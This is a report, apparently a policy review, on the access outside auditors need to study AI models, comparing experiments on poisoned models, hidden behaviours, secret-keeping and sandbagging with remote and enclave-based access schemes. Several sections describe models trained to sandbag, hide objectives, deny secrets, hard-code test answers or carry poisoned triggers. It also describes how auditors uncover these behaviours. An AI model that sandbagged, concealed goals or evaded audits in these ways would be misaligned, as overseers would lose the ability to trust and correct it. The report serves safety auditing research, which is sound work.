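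Bucknall and Trager counted a model as in-house if a paper's authors or their organisation had built it, so an in-house model isn't necessarily powerful. Some interpretability research used models with a single layer and as few as four attention components. A university could train such a model without a company's help.

Open models have improved a great deal since the survey. Several of the experiments described below use Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta that didn't exist in April 2023.

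### What researchers said they were missing

Bucknall and Trager also interviewed 12 researchers, mostly for about half an hour each. Eight were mainly academics and four worked for AI companies. Six worked on alignment, four on evaluation and two on interpretability.

Seven of the eight academics said access strongly influenced which projects they took on. One said their laboratory had passed over entire projects in favour of others "to avoid the limitations". Projects passed over in this way could not have appeared in the survey of papers.

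Eight interviewees, including three of the four from companies, complained about missing information. One wanted to compare OpenAI's fine-tuning service with fine-tuning on another model, but didn't know whether OpenAI updated the whole model or only a small part of it. The interviewee's group guessed that OpenAI updated only a small part, and used a matching method on the other model. If they guessed wrong, they compared two different kinds of training.

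Another interviewee studied how training affects behaviour it wasn't meant to change. Suppose a model trained on human feedback becomes more inclined to avoid being shut down. This would be worrying if the model had developed the preference by itself, but much less so if some training examples expressed it. Researchers need access to the training data to tell which happened.

Evaluation researchers were the most content with ordinary queries. One saw "lots of low-hanging fruit" in tests that only compare inputs with outputs, although a PhD student said running enough of them for statistical significance was expensive. Interpretability researchers needed far more access, and one said the field would need "everything", including full access to the model's code.

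Several interviewees doubted that access to the internals of a large model would have helped much in 2023. One was fairly confident that no interpretability method was advanced enough to support firm claims about safety. Another wouldn't have known what to do with a large model's activations. Twelve interviews are too few to establish how common these views were, and people may misjudge the value of access they have never had.

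### Adding probabilities and an earlier version

Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) compared several permissions on one auditing task in *Localize-and-Detect*. They studied poisoning, in which an attacker slips bad examples into a model's fine-tuning data. One of their poisoned models mentions Guatemala in most of the short verses it writes. The auditor doesn't know which task the attacker targeted or what the attacker added.

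The main test used 108 poisoned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each fine-tuned on 1,000 harmless examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The auditor could query the model from before and after fine-tuning, and had a list of 141 tasks that included the right one.

The audit begins with probabilities. The earlier version continues a prompt for up to 64 tokens, both models read the same text, and the auditor compares their next-token probabilities at each position using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

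D = ½ Σ p_i log(p_i / m_i) + ½ Σ q_i log(q_i / m_i), where m_i = (p_i + q_i) / 2

Here p_i and q_i are the probabilities that the two models give to token i. D is zero if the models agree exactly and about 0.69, using natural logarithms, if they have no possible token in common. In the earlier four-word example, "all" had a probability of 0.44 and "that" had 0.08. If fine-tuning swapped those two values, D would be about 0.14.

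The auditor averages D over each task's prompts and shortlists the three tasks with the highest averages. The next step, which needs only text, is to collect both models' replies on those tasks and look for a phrase that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's replies and in none of the earlier version's.

The shortlist included the poisoned task for 73 of the 108 models with full probabilities, and for 76 with only the probabilities of the five most likely tokens and the combined probability of all the others. An auditor can calculate the combined probability by subtracting the other five from one, so the top five log-probabilities were as useful as those for the whole vocabulary.

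Sun and colleagues also ran the phrase search on all 141 tasks, without using probabilities to choose among them. This full search named the right task for 16 of the 108 poisoned models and raised false alarms on 21 of 30 clean ones. In the same run, the version that used probabilities to shortlist tasks named the right task for 55 poisoned models and raised one false alarm. The full search also took about 31 times as much computing time. Log-probabilities therefore helped this method a great deal, though a method designed for text alone might narrow the gap.

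Sun and colleagues also tried to locate the poisoned task from model internals, but differences in the two models' attention activations or hidden states worked no better than the probabilities. They call their method black-box, but it uses log-probabilities, which count as grey-box access under Casper and colleagues' definitions.

Access to the earlier version of the model mattered at least as much as access to the probabilities. When Sun and colleagues specified which task to examine, the phrase search caught 64 of the 108 poisoned models and raised no false alarms in 430 tests on clean ones. Without comparisons to the earlier version's replies, it caught 107 but raised 96 false alarms, because many phrases are common in a given kind of text. For a closed model, the equivalent would be access to a checkpoint from before the suspect training.

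### Prompts against internals

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to hide something and another tries to find out what it is hiding. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites a game from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) in which the model had learned to exploit flaws in how its training scored it, and to conceal this. Three of four human teams found the hidden objective.

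A game like this is weak evidence about the value of any one permission. Teams differ in skill, methods and luck, and four teams are too few for those differences to average out. Once the players know the answer, they can't replay the game with different access.

Sheshadri and colleagues avoided this problem by using an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They made four versions for each behaviour by combining two methods of instilling it with two methods of training the model not to confess.

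The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and set its system prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent one extra tool at a time and ran 16 audits of every model with each tool. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each audit and succeeded if any of them was right.

| Extra tool | Access required | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | Ordinary chat | 30.9% |
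| Prefill, user turns or raw text, used directly | Control over the format of the prompt | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefill, with help from a second model | Control over the format of the prompt | 51.6% |
| User turns, with help from a second model | Control over the format of the prompt | 53.2% |
| Raw text, with help from a second model | Control over the format of the prompt | 58.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | Activations | 22.3% |

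"User turns" means that the model writes the user's next message instead of a reply. "Raw text" means that it continues a passage with no chat format. The second model's job was to write a varied set of inputs, run them all and return the results to the agent.

Steering adds a chosen pattern to the model's activations. The other white-box tools were a second kind of steering, based on prefills that draw out confessions, and three ways of reading activations:

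- Sparse autoencoders split activations into features that people can label.
- The logit lens turns activations from the middle of the network into guesses at the next token.
- Activation oracles are language models that describe another model's activations in words.

The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. They lowered the rate by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession.

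The results for individual behaviours are just as uneven. One set of models criticised proposals to regulate AI. The agent found this in one of 16 audits of the easiest version using chat alone, compared with eight of 16 using a sparse autoencoder, 14 using an activation oracle and 15 using assisted prefill. Another set gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this, but when the model wrote user turns, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent inferred the behaviour from this in 15 of 16 audits of one version.

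Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, also found that prompting methods did best. They trained three families of models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. Models in one family answered questions as if they knew whether the user was a man or a woman, but claimed not to know. This resembles the earlier example of a chatbot and its users' politics.

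A smaller model then had to guess the secret. When it could write the start of the secret-keeper's reply, with a prefill such as "My secret is:", it succeeded more than 90% of the time on two of the three families. Information from activations also helped, but less. Cywiński and colleagues suggest this is because a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so the activations during a refusal often contain no trace of it.

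The best tools in both experiments need prefill or something like it, which Anthropic has withdrawn from its newest models, so ordinary customers of those models lack the access that mattered most in these experiments. Cywiński and colleagues describe sampling from a half-written user turn as non-standard. An auditor with a normal account for Claude Fable 5.2 is in roughly the same position as the agent with no extra tool, which succeeded 35.5% of the time.

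It isn't clear how much of the improvement to 58% came from the permission itself. When the agent used prefill, user turns or raw text without help, it did no better than with chat, so the improvement depended on the varied inputs from the second model. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't provide the same help for ordinary chat. The closest comparison is the automated test conversations, which used a fairly narrow set of scenarios, mostly about high-stakes sabotage.

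Prompting doesn't always work better than examining a model's internals. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a test for bias that uses those internals. The test often indicated substantial bias where a conventional black-box test showed little, and a different black-box test then confirmed the bias. In such a case, queries could have revealed the problem, but the auditor needed the internals to learn that the first queries had missed it.

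### Adding fine-tuning

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could tell which models were deliberately doing badly on tests. Three or four people examined five models, two of which were sandbagging. They had 160 person-hours to work with prompts, transcripts and activations, then another 80 in which they could also train the models.

The table shows the auditors' estimates of the probability that each model was sandbagging. These estimates are probably exaggerated, because the rules rewarded confident answers.

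| Model | What it did | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The auditors judged one model correctly without training and two with it. Tossing a coin would have got two or three right on average, so neither total is impressive, and the reasons for each judgement are more useful.

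Prompting Cedar and reading its transcripts did not show the auditors that it was underperforming deliberately. Its makers had trained it to imitate a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked genuine. The auditors trusted it enough to name it as the only model fit for release.

The auditors had trained probes to recognise deception from a model's activations, and Cedar's scores were clearly raised across many tests. But the auditors didn't trust the probes enough to act on them, partly because harmless habits, such as Baobab's learned overuse of double negatives, could also raise the scores.

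When the auditors fine-tuned Cedar on a single correct answer to a test question, its score rose sharply, which suggested that it had been hiding its ability to do the task. The auditors ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking tasks. When Taylor and colleagues did so after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points.

Harmless models sometimes improved as well. One of them, Baobab, gained ten points on a set of difficult science questions, so the auditors kept suspecting it of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues conclude that this kind of training is better at removing sandbagging than at proving it was there. An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need proof of sandbagging.

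The two phases aren't perfectly comparable. The same people audited the same models in both, so they knew the models better by the time they could train them. But they had half as many hours in the second phase, and nobody had told them how they had done in the first.

### What auditors knew in advance

Background information can matter as much as access to the model. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports tests on models that secretly served a particular party's interests. The auditors only sent queries, but they did so with four different levels of background information.

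At the three lower levels, five standard prompting techniques detected nothing in any of the models, even at the third level, where auditors knew what condition triggered the behaviour. Only auditors at the top level, who also knew whom the model was loyal to, succeeded. Their automated conversations brought out the behaviour in 40% to 70% of cases, depending on the model.

Even so, detections weren't always convincing. One of the ordinary models used for comparison gave answers that looked loyal 70% of the time. Knowing what to look for can make an auditor more likely to see loyalty in a model that has none.

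The other experiments also gave auditors information that a real auditor might lack. Cywiński and colleagues told their auditors what kind of secret to expect, Sun and colleagues included the poisoned task in the auditor's list, and all 56 models in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour. Because of this, and because the agent had ten guesses, AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms. False alarms were the auditors' main problem in the sandbagging game, so a tool that does well in AuditBench could still be a poor guide to whether a given model is safe.

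### Permissions and the tools that use them

Researchers' access determines which experiments they can run, but their success rate also depends on the tool and on the person or agent using it. In AuditBench, steering models towards honesty lowered the agent's success rate by 13 percentage points, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent wasted effort investigating them.

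The agent also neglected tools that could have helped. In two-thirds of the audits that offered raw text completion, the agent never used it. In another audit, the model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the test answers. A sparse autoencoder picked up features related to competitive programming, which was a strong hint, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of following it up.

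These are the failures of one agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of the same tools. Human interpretability researchers might also get more from a sparse autoencoder than Haiku did.

The tools are also changing quickly. In 2023, one of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees thought that no interpretability technique was mature enough to run on the largest models. Three years later, Sheshadri and colleagues ran five white-box tools on a model with 70 billion parameters, though they had to filter the output heavily before an agent could use it. If a company refuses access to activations because of today's success rates, its evidence may soon be out of date.

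With fine-tuning, by contrast, a simple method already works. In the sandbagging game, training on one example was enough to restore the performance of both dishonest models. But training the models not to refuse requests had no effect on the sandbagging, and training on one kind of test didn't reliably reveal sandbagging on another. An evaluator therefore needs permission to fine-tune on the same kind of task as the test, and an interface that offers only a fixed set of training data might not be enough.

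Log-probabilities need even less skill to use, and their statistical advantage over repeated sampling is the safest of these benefits to count on.

### From test models to closed frontier models

Nearly all this evidence comes from open models that researchers altered for the purpose, and much of it comes from one model, Llama 3.3 70B. That model underlies AuditBench's main results, both sandbagging models, and one of the three model families in the secret-keeping study, so a peculiarity of it could affect all three sets of results.

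Deliberately training a model to hold a secret can make the secret unusually easy to read from the model's internals. Cywiński and colleagues at first trained two of their model families without any unrelated conversations, which left traces of the secret in the activations and made white-box methods look unrealistically effective on one of the families. They corrected this by adding at least ten times as much ordinary chat. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their own models might have a similar weakness, because each was trained to have a single, narrow behaviour.

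Artificial training may also make prompting methods more effective. Raw text completion worked especially well on models that had learned their behaviour by reading about it, succeeding in over 80% of audits. A model trained on documents about its own flaws is likely to write more of them. On the hardest models in AuditBench, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which of these models most resembles a frontier model with a flaw that developed by accident.

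Commercial models are also trained on far more varied material than the models in the main poisoning test, whose harmless examples came from just 20 tasks. When Sun and colleagues retrained 12 of those models with examples from 40 or 100 tasks, their method named the right task for at most two of them, down from eight. Extending the shortlist from three tasks to ten brought the number back to eight, but at over three times the cost of that step. An auditor of a leading company's model might need a longer list still.

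Researchers doing white-box work on a closed model would also lack published sparse autoencoders. AuditBench used ones that the company Goodfire had already published for Llama 3.3 70B, and Cywiński and colleagues chose their models partly because such tools existed. Outsiders who gained access to a closed model's activations would have to train their own or ask the company for the ones it uses. Without them, access to activations could be of little use for the first few weeks.

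The experiments also provide little evidence on the value of seeing a model's chain of thought, one of the forms of access that outside evaluators of closed models most often receive. Taylor and colleagues point out that their models had learned to sandbag directly, without reasoning about it, so reading their reasoning would not have exposed them. A frontier model that deliberately underperformed might write down its plan, in which case an evaluator with only queries and raw reasoning could do much better than the results for black-box methods suggest.

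The explanations are more likely than the percentages to apply to other models. A checkpoint from before the suspect training helps an auditor separate new behaviour from old in any model, and fine-tuning can test for a hidden ability whatever the model's size. It is much less certain whether activations reveal more than prompts. A company could test this by training a hidden behaviour into a copy of one of its own models and giving several outside teams different forms of access. To measure false alarms, it would also have to include some copies without a hidden behaviour.

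## Whether internals can be studied without handing over the weights

Taxonomies of model access usually put having the weights at or near the top, because anyone who has them can run almost any experiment on the model. But few of those experiments require the researcher to have a copy. Under what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, the company keeps the weights on its own servers and runs the researcher's experiments there. The researcher depends on the company to keep the model available and to approve unusual requests.

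### Sending the experiment to the model

The best working example is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which the US National Science Foundation supports. It keeps large open models running on shared processors, and researchers send it experiments using a free software library, NNsight. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the library on Llama 3.1 8B with the prompt "The truth is the". The experiment tests how the next word changes when three neurons (single values inside a layer's feedforward network) become very active.

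1. On an ordinary computer, the researcher writes a few lines of Python that name the model, the layer and the neurons (numbers 394, 5,490 and 8,929). The code sets those neurons to 10 at the last token of the prompt and marks the model's output to be saved.
2. NNsight doesn't run these lines yet. It turns them into an intervention graph, a record of each operation and the point in the model where it reads or changes a value.
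3. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF. If a model is too large for one processor, every processor that holds part of it gets the whole graph.
4. NDIF runs the model on the prompt, replaces the three values with 10 when it reaches the chosen layer, and continues the calculation from there.
5. NDIF sends back the output that the researcher marked, and the researcher's computer picks the token with the highest logit.

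When the researcher switches on the three neurons, the model produces a word with the opposite meaning, such as "lie" instead of "truth". The researcher has changed the activations of an eight-billion-parameter model without downloading its weights, and could save the activations with one more line of code.

NNsight can also compute gradients and run training loops. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, it can express any experiment researchers could write with the standard tools on their own hardware. The main restriction is the logical one that an experiment can't use a value from late in a run to change an earlier value in the same run.

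For large models, running experiments remotely on NDIF can be quicker than using one's own processors, because NDIF has already loaded the weights. In tests on models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters, NDIF was faster from about 3 billion upwards. Running the whole experiment on the servers that host the model also saves time. An earlier system, Petals, was much slower for this kind of work because it sends activations to the user's computer for editing and then back again.

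Publishing weights had not been enough to get researchers to study large models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Much better open models existed, but they were expensive and difficult to run, which is the problem NDIF addresses.

NDIF does not offer closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude. Its safeguards stop one user's experiment from interfering with another's, but they haven't really been tested against theft, since users could download the same weights elsewhere. To offer a closed model this way, a company would have to add strict limits on what an experiment can save, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider technically feasible.

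Anthropic has had a similar system for its own staff, Garçon, since at least 2021. Garçon lets researchers run any code on a remote model, so each researcher needs a separate running copy for safety. Enough processors to run Llama 3.1 405B cost about $300,000 in early 2025, so ten groups with a copy each would need about $3 million of hardware. On NDIF they could share one copy, though they might have to wait for each other.

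### Rehearsing on a mock model

A company may not want to run an outsider's code with access to its model weights. It can read the code first, and the researcher can write the code without seeing anything secret by using a mock, which has the same structure as the real model or dataset but invented contents. The non-profit OpenMined has built a free library, PySyft, for this. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a process in which the researcher proposes a question, the model's owner approves it, and the researcher receives only the answer.

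The method works well for data. In OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data*, an outside evaluator used mock data to decide what to ask, then ran the analysis on a developer's private training data without being able to read it.

A mock model is less helpful for interpretability. It can show whether the code in the "truth" experiment runs, but its weights are invented, so its neuron 394 has no particular effect on the word "truth". Researchers find such neurons by trying many things on the real model and following up on whatever looks interesting. Mocks are better suited to tests that researchers have already designed.

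Approval also takes time. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a 2024 trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute in which a single small evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files, running the code and delivering the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People on a joint call spent the rest agreeing on the computation. At that rate, an interpretability researcher trying 20 variations would need more than nine hours of everyone's time. Both organisations also had to run servers and open their firewalls to each other.

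The company could cut these delays by approving a whole class of experiments at once, such as any probe that returns only its score. But the company would then decide which classes to approve. *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, a case study on the UK government's website, warns that a company with a custom-built interface could cite the cost of extending it as a reason to refuse any audit it doesn't support.

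### Privacy for the evaluator

When a company reads an evaluator's code, it learns how the test works. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that evaluators need protection as much as companies do. They define the problem with sets. P_M is what the model's owner wants to hide from the evaluator, and R_E is what the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E and R_M are the same things with the roles reversed. A mutual privacy problem exists when both overlaps contain something:

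P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

For example, an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot's activations reveal its users' politics needs those activations, which the company wants to hide. The company needs to know that the auditor is doing only the agreed work. The simplest way to check is to watch, but this would show the company the auditor's test conversations.

If researchers' test conversations end up in the training data, later results will be worthless. It can also be worth hiding the test method from the company, which could otherwise tailor the model's behavior to it. Bucknall and colleagues compare this risk to the Volkswagen case, in which cars detected official emissions tests and polluted less during them. An AI company wouldn't need such a detector, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model being tested.

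Bucknall and colleagues object that earlier proposals, including those of Casper and colleagues, mainly protect the company. If the model stays on the company's servers, the evaluator has to trust a promise that nobody is recording the test. Evaluators also have little power to demand better terms, because a company that volunteered for an evaluation can withdraw.

One counter-argument is that companies know their models best and can help evaluators who share their methods with them. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators more access and information, even if the evaluators then spend time rediscovering what the company already knows. A second counter-argument is that the public can't judge a secret test. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an accreditation body could vet the evaluators, and that tests on less sensitive subjects could be more open.

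The case for secrecy is strongest for a fixed set of questions that evaluators want to reuse, and weaker for a one-off interpretability study whose authors will publish their methods anyway.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor whose contents are hidden even from the owner of the machine. Before anyone sends it confidential data, the hardware signs a record of the software it is running, from the start-up code to the evaluation program. Each party can check that the record matches the software it approved. The company then sends its encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends encrypted test questions. The enclave runs the agreed code, releases the results to whoever the parties have chosen, and erases the rest.

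The 2024 trial used an enclave on an NVIDIA H100 processor, but no confidential models or test data. GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's tests. The outside researcher could also see the model's full architecture.

A test with confidential weights and prompts followed in August 2026. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes how two organisations tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in enclaves on Google's cloud. AVERI, an American institute for AI auditing, used unpublished prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. Neither could see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the replies. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI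 evaluations*, say that Google already protected outside testers' prompts with contracts and a policy of not logging them. The enclave adds cryptographic evidence that the prompts stay private.

*Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes the procedure. Either the evaluator or the company pays for the enclave. They can exchange mocks if their programs have to fit closely together. Each can also redact parts of its code before the other reviews it.

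The Gemini tests used only prompts and replies, so they were black-box evaluations under unusually strong protection. The same equipment could in principle run a probe, but activations make the privacy problem harder. Google could safely let replies leave unseen, since ordinary customers receive replies from the same model every day. A company would probably want to inspect activations before they left, and might learn about the test that way. The enclave could instead release only a probe's final score. That would be enough for the auditor studying users' politics, but not for a researcher who needs to look through activations to decide what to test next.

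Scale is another uncertainty, because GPT-2 is tiny and a frontier model needs many processors. Trask and colleagues warn that large groups of enclaves could leak information in ways that a single enclave doesn't. Researchers have also found flaws in earlier generations of secure hardware.

Cryptography can sometimes replace access altogether. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which a company commits to a set of weights before the auditor chooses test sequences, so the company can't adjust the model to suit them. The company produces a mathematical proof that the auditor can check without seeing the weights or the training data. For the operations benchmarked in the paper, this took 131 seconds on a model with 13 billion parameters. Such a proof can confirm a claim that someone has already stated precisely, but it doesn't let a researcher explore the model.

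### Working on company premises

The low-technology solution is to have researchers work where the weights are kept. Casper and colleagues suggest secure rooms at the developer's offices, where auditors could have unrestricted white-box access without taking away a copy of the weights. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. On-site work is more flexible than an interface because nobody has to foresee every experiment. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI have a version of this arrangement, though not necessarily with access to internals.

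On-site access is expensive because of travel and staff time, and it protects the company much better than the evaluator, because the evaluator works on the company's machines. Brundage and colleagues describe one possible remedy, a "clean team" of staff who may see confidential information but take no part in competitive decisions. If a clean team reviewed the evaluators' code, the people who train the model would not need to see the test.

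Contracts can provide some protection that technical measures can't. Financial auditors sign confidentiality agreements, train in handling secrets and, in the United States, must follow legal rules on conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues argue that similar rules could make AI auditors no riskier than a company's own staff, whom competitors regularly try to hire. They are less sure that companies could enforce such rules on visiting auditors without new laws.

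### What the results give away

Some researchers Bucknall and Trager interviewed in 2023 doubted that interpretability research could be done remotely. One, who said the field needed "everything", thought it might one day be possible through an interface, but not yet. NNsight, which appeared in 2024, has resolved much of this objection for open models. Another interviewee thought researchers could already map which parts of a model matter for a task without seeing any of the numbers inside.

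A model's architecture is harder to hide than its weights. The code for the "truth" experiment refers to neuron 8,929, so anyone who reads it knows that the layer has at least that many neurons. NNsight users also download an outline of the model that contains its structure but no weights. Revealing these details is harmless for Llama, whose architecture is public, but companies guard them on closed models because they are valuable. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms, including better architectures, halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months.

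Trask and colleagues suggest adding NNsight to enclaves to keep the architecture private. For that to work, the company would have to replace the outline of the architecture with something vaguer, such as "a layer about halfway through". Researchers could still train a probe on that layer, but they would struggle to compare their results with another group's.

Companies can also limit how much data leaves their servers. Suppose a model represents each token with 8,000 numbers of two bytes each. The activations for one token in each of 1,000 conversations then take up 16 megabytes, while a probe's score takes up a few bytes. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes, so a company should notice an attempt to copy them directly. But size is an imperfect guide to sensitivity, since a small file can reveal more than a large one. Casper and colleagues therefore propose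 a process in which a company can object to a specific request and someone else settles the dispute.

### Ranking access by risk and by usefulness

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rate eight types of access against eight security risks in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They work for RUSI, the British defence institute, and drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some from AI companies. Google supported the project. A high rating means an attack would be much harder without that type of access. The first two columns below summarise their matrix, and the third adds a typical research use for comparison.

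| Type of access | Risks rated high | Typical research use |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Bypassing safeguards | Tests of behaviour |
| Reading internals | Model theft; accidental exposure | Probes and other interpretability work |
| Changing internals | Manipulation; bypassing safeguards; weaponisation; access that outlasts its permission | Fine-tuning to find hidden abilities; ablations |
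| Configuration | None | Separating the system prompt's effects from the model's |
| Training data | Reconstruction of the model's capabilities; accidental exposure | Tracing behaviour to its source |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure | Choosing tests the company hasn't run |
| Tools and scaffolding | Access that outlasts its permission | Tests of agents |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials; access that outlasts its permission | Little, for most studies of a model |

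Reading internals is rated riskier for theft and changing them riskier for manipulation, so even the risks don't form a single scale. Hurel and colleagues still conclude that changing internals carries the most risk overall. They rank queries and evaluation data lowest, although their own ratings put configuration below queries.

Ranking the permissions by usefulness would give a quite different order from ranking them by risk. Fine-tuning is among the riskiest permissions, but it also gave the clearest evidence against Cedar, the hidden sandbagger. Access to the computing infrastructure has two high risk ratings and would help few researchers. The system prompt has no high risk ratings and can explain a puzzling refusal, so a company could share it early. Queries can let a tester get past the safeguards, which is a risk, but doing so also reveals a weakness the company needs to know about.

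The ratings depend heavily on how access works in practice. "Reading internals" covers weights and activations, and its high rating for theft is based on direct copying of the weights, which a good interface prevents. "Changing internals" has a high rating for manipulation, which Hurel and colleagues define as a lasting change that affects everyone who uses the model later. Fine-tuning a separate copy and deleting it afterwards avoids such a change. Hurel and colleagues recommend controls including enclaves, isolated fine-tuning and logins that expire. A high rating is therefore a better reason to add controls than to refuse access.

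The matrix also shows that access labels can change meaning between papers. Hurel and colleagues borrow AL1 to AL3 from Charnock and colleagues but place the system prompt and the raw chain of thought at AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues include both in AL1.

### What companies have offered on closed models

Several permissions that depend on the weights or the training data already work without a copy, as OpenAI's fine-tuning service shows.

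| Permission | Offered without a copy? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | Partly | OpenAI's API, for some models |
| Supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning | Yes, but closing | OpenAI's service, until January 2027 |
| Queries that the company can't see | Yes, in a pilot | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| Analysis of private training data | Yes, at least once | OpenMined's training-data evaluation |
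| Fine-tuning with a custom loss | No public example | NNsight, on open models |
| Reading or changing activations | No public example | NDIF, on open models |
| Gradients | No public example | NDIF, on open models |

The missing permissions are those that distinguish white-box research from other research. NDIF has shown that researchers can use them remotely, and in the Gemini pilot a company was willing to put a commercial model in an enclave with someone else's secret test. Nobody has publicly combined the two on a closed model. A first attempt could use an older model and a probe that returns only its score, which would test the security without risking the company's best system.

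NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and data owners, and plans to use the results to develop voluntary standards. If those standards cover only prompts and replies, companies could meet them without letting outsiders study a model's internals.
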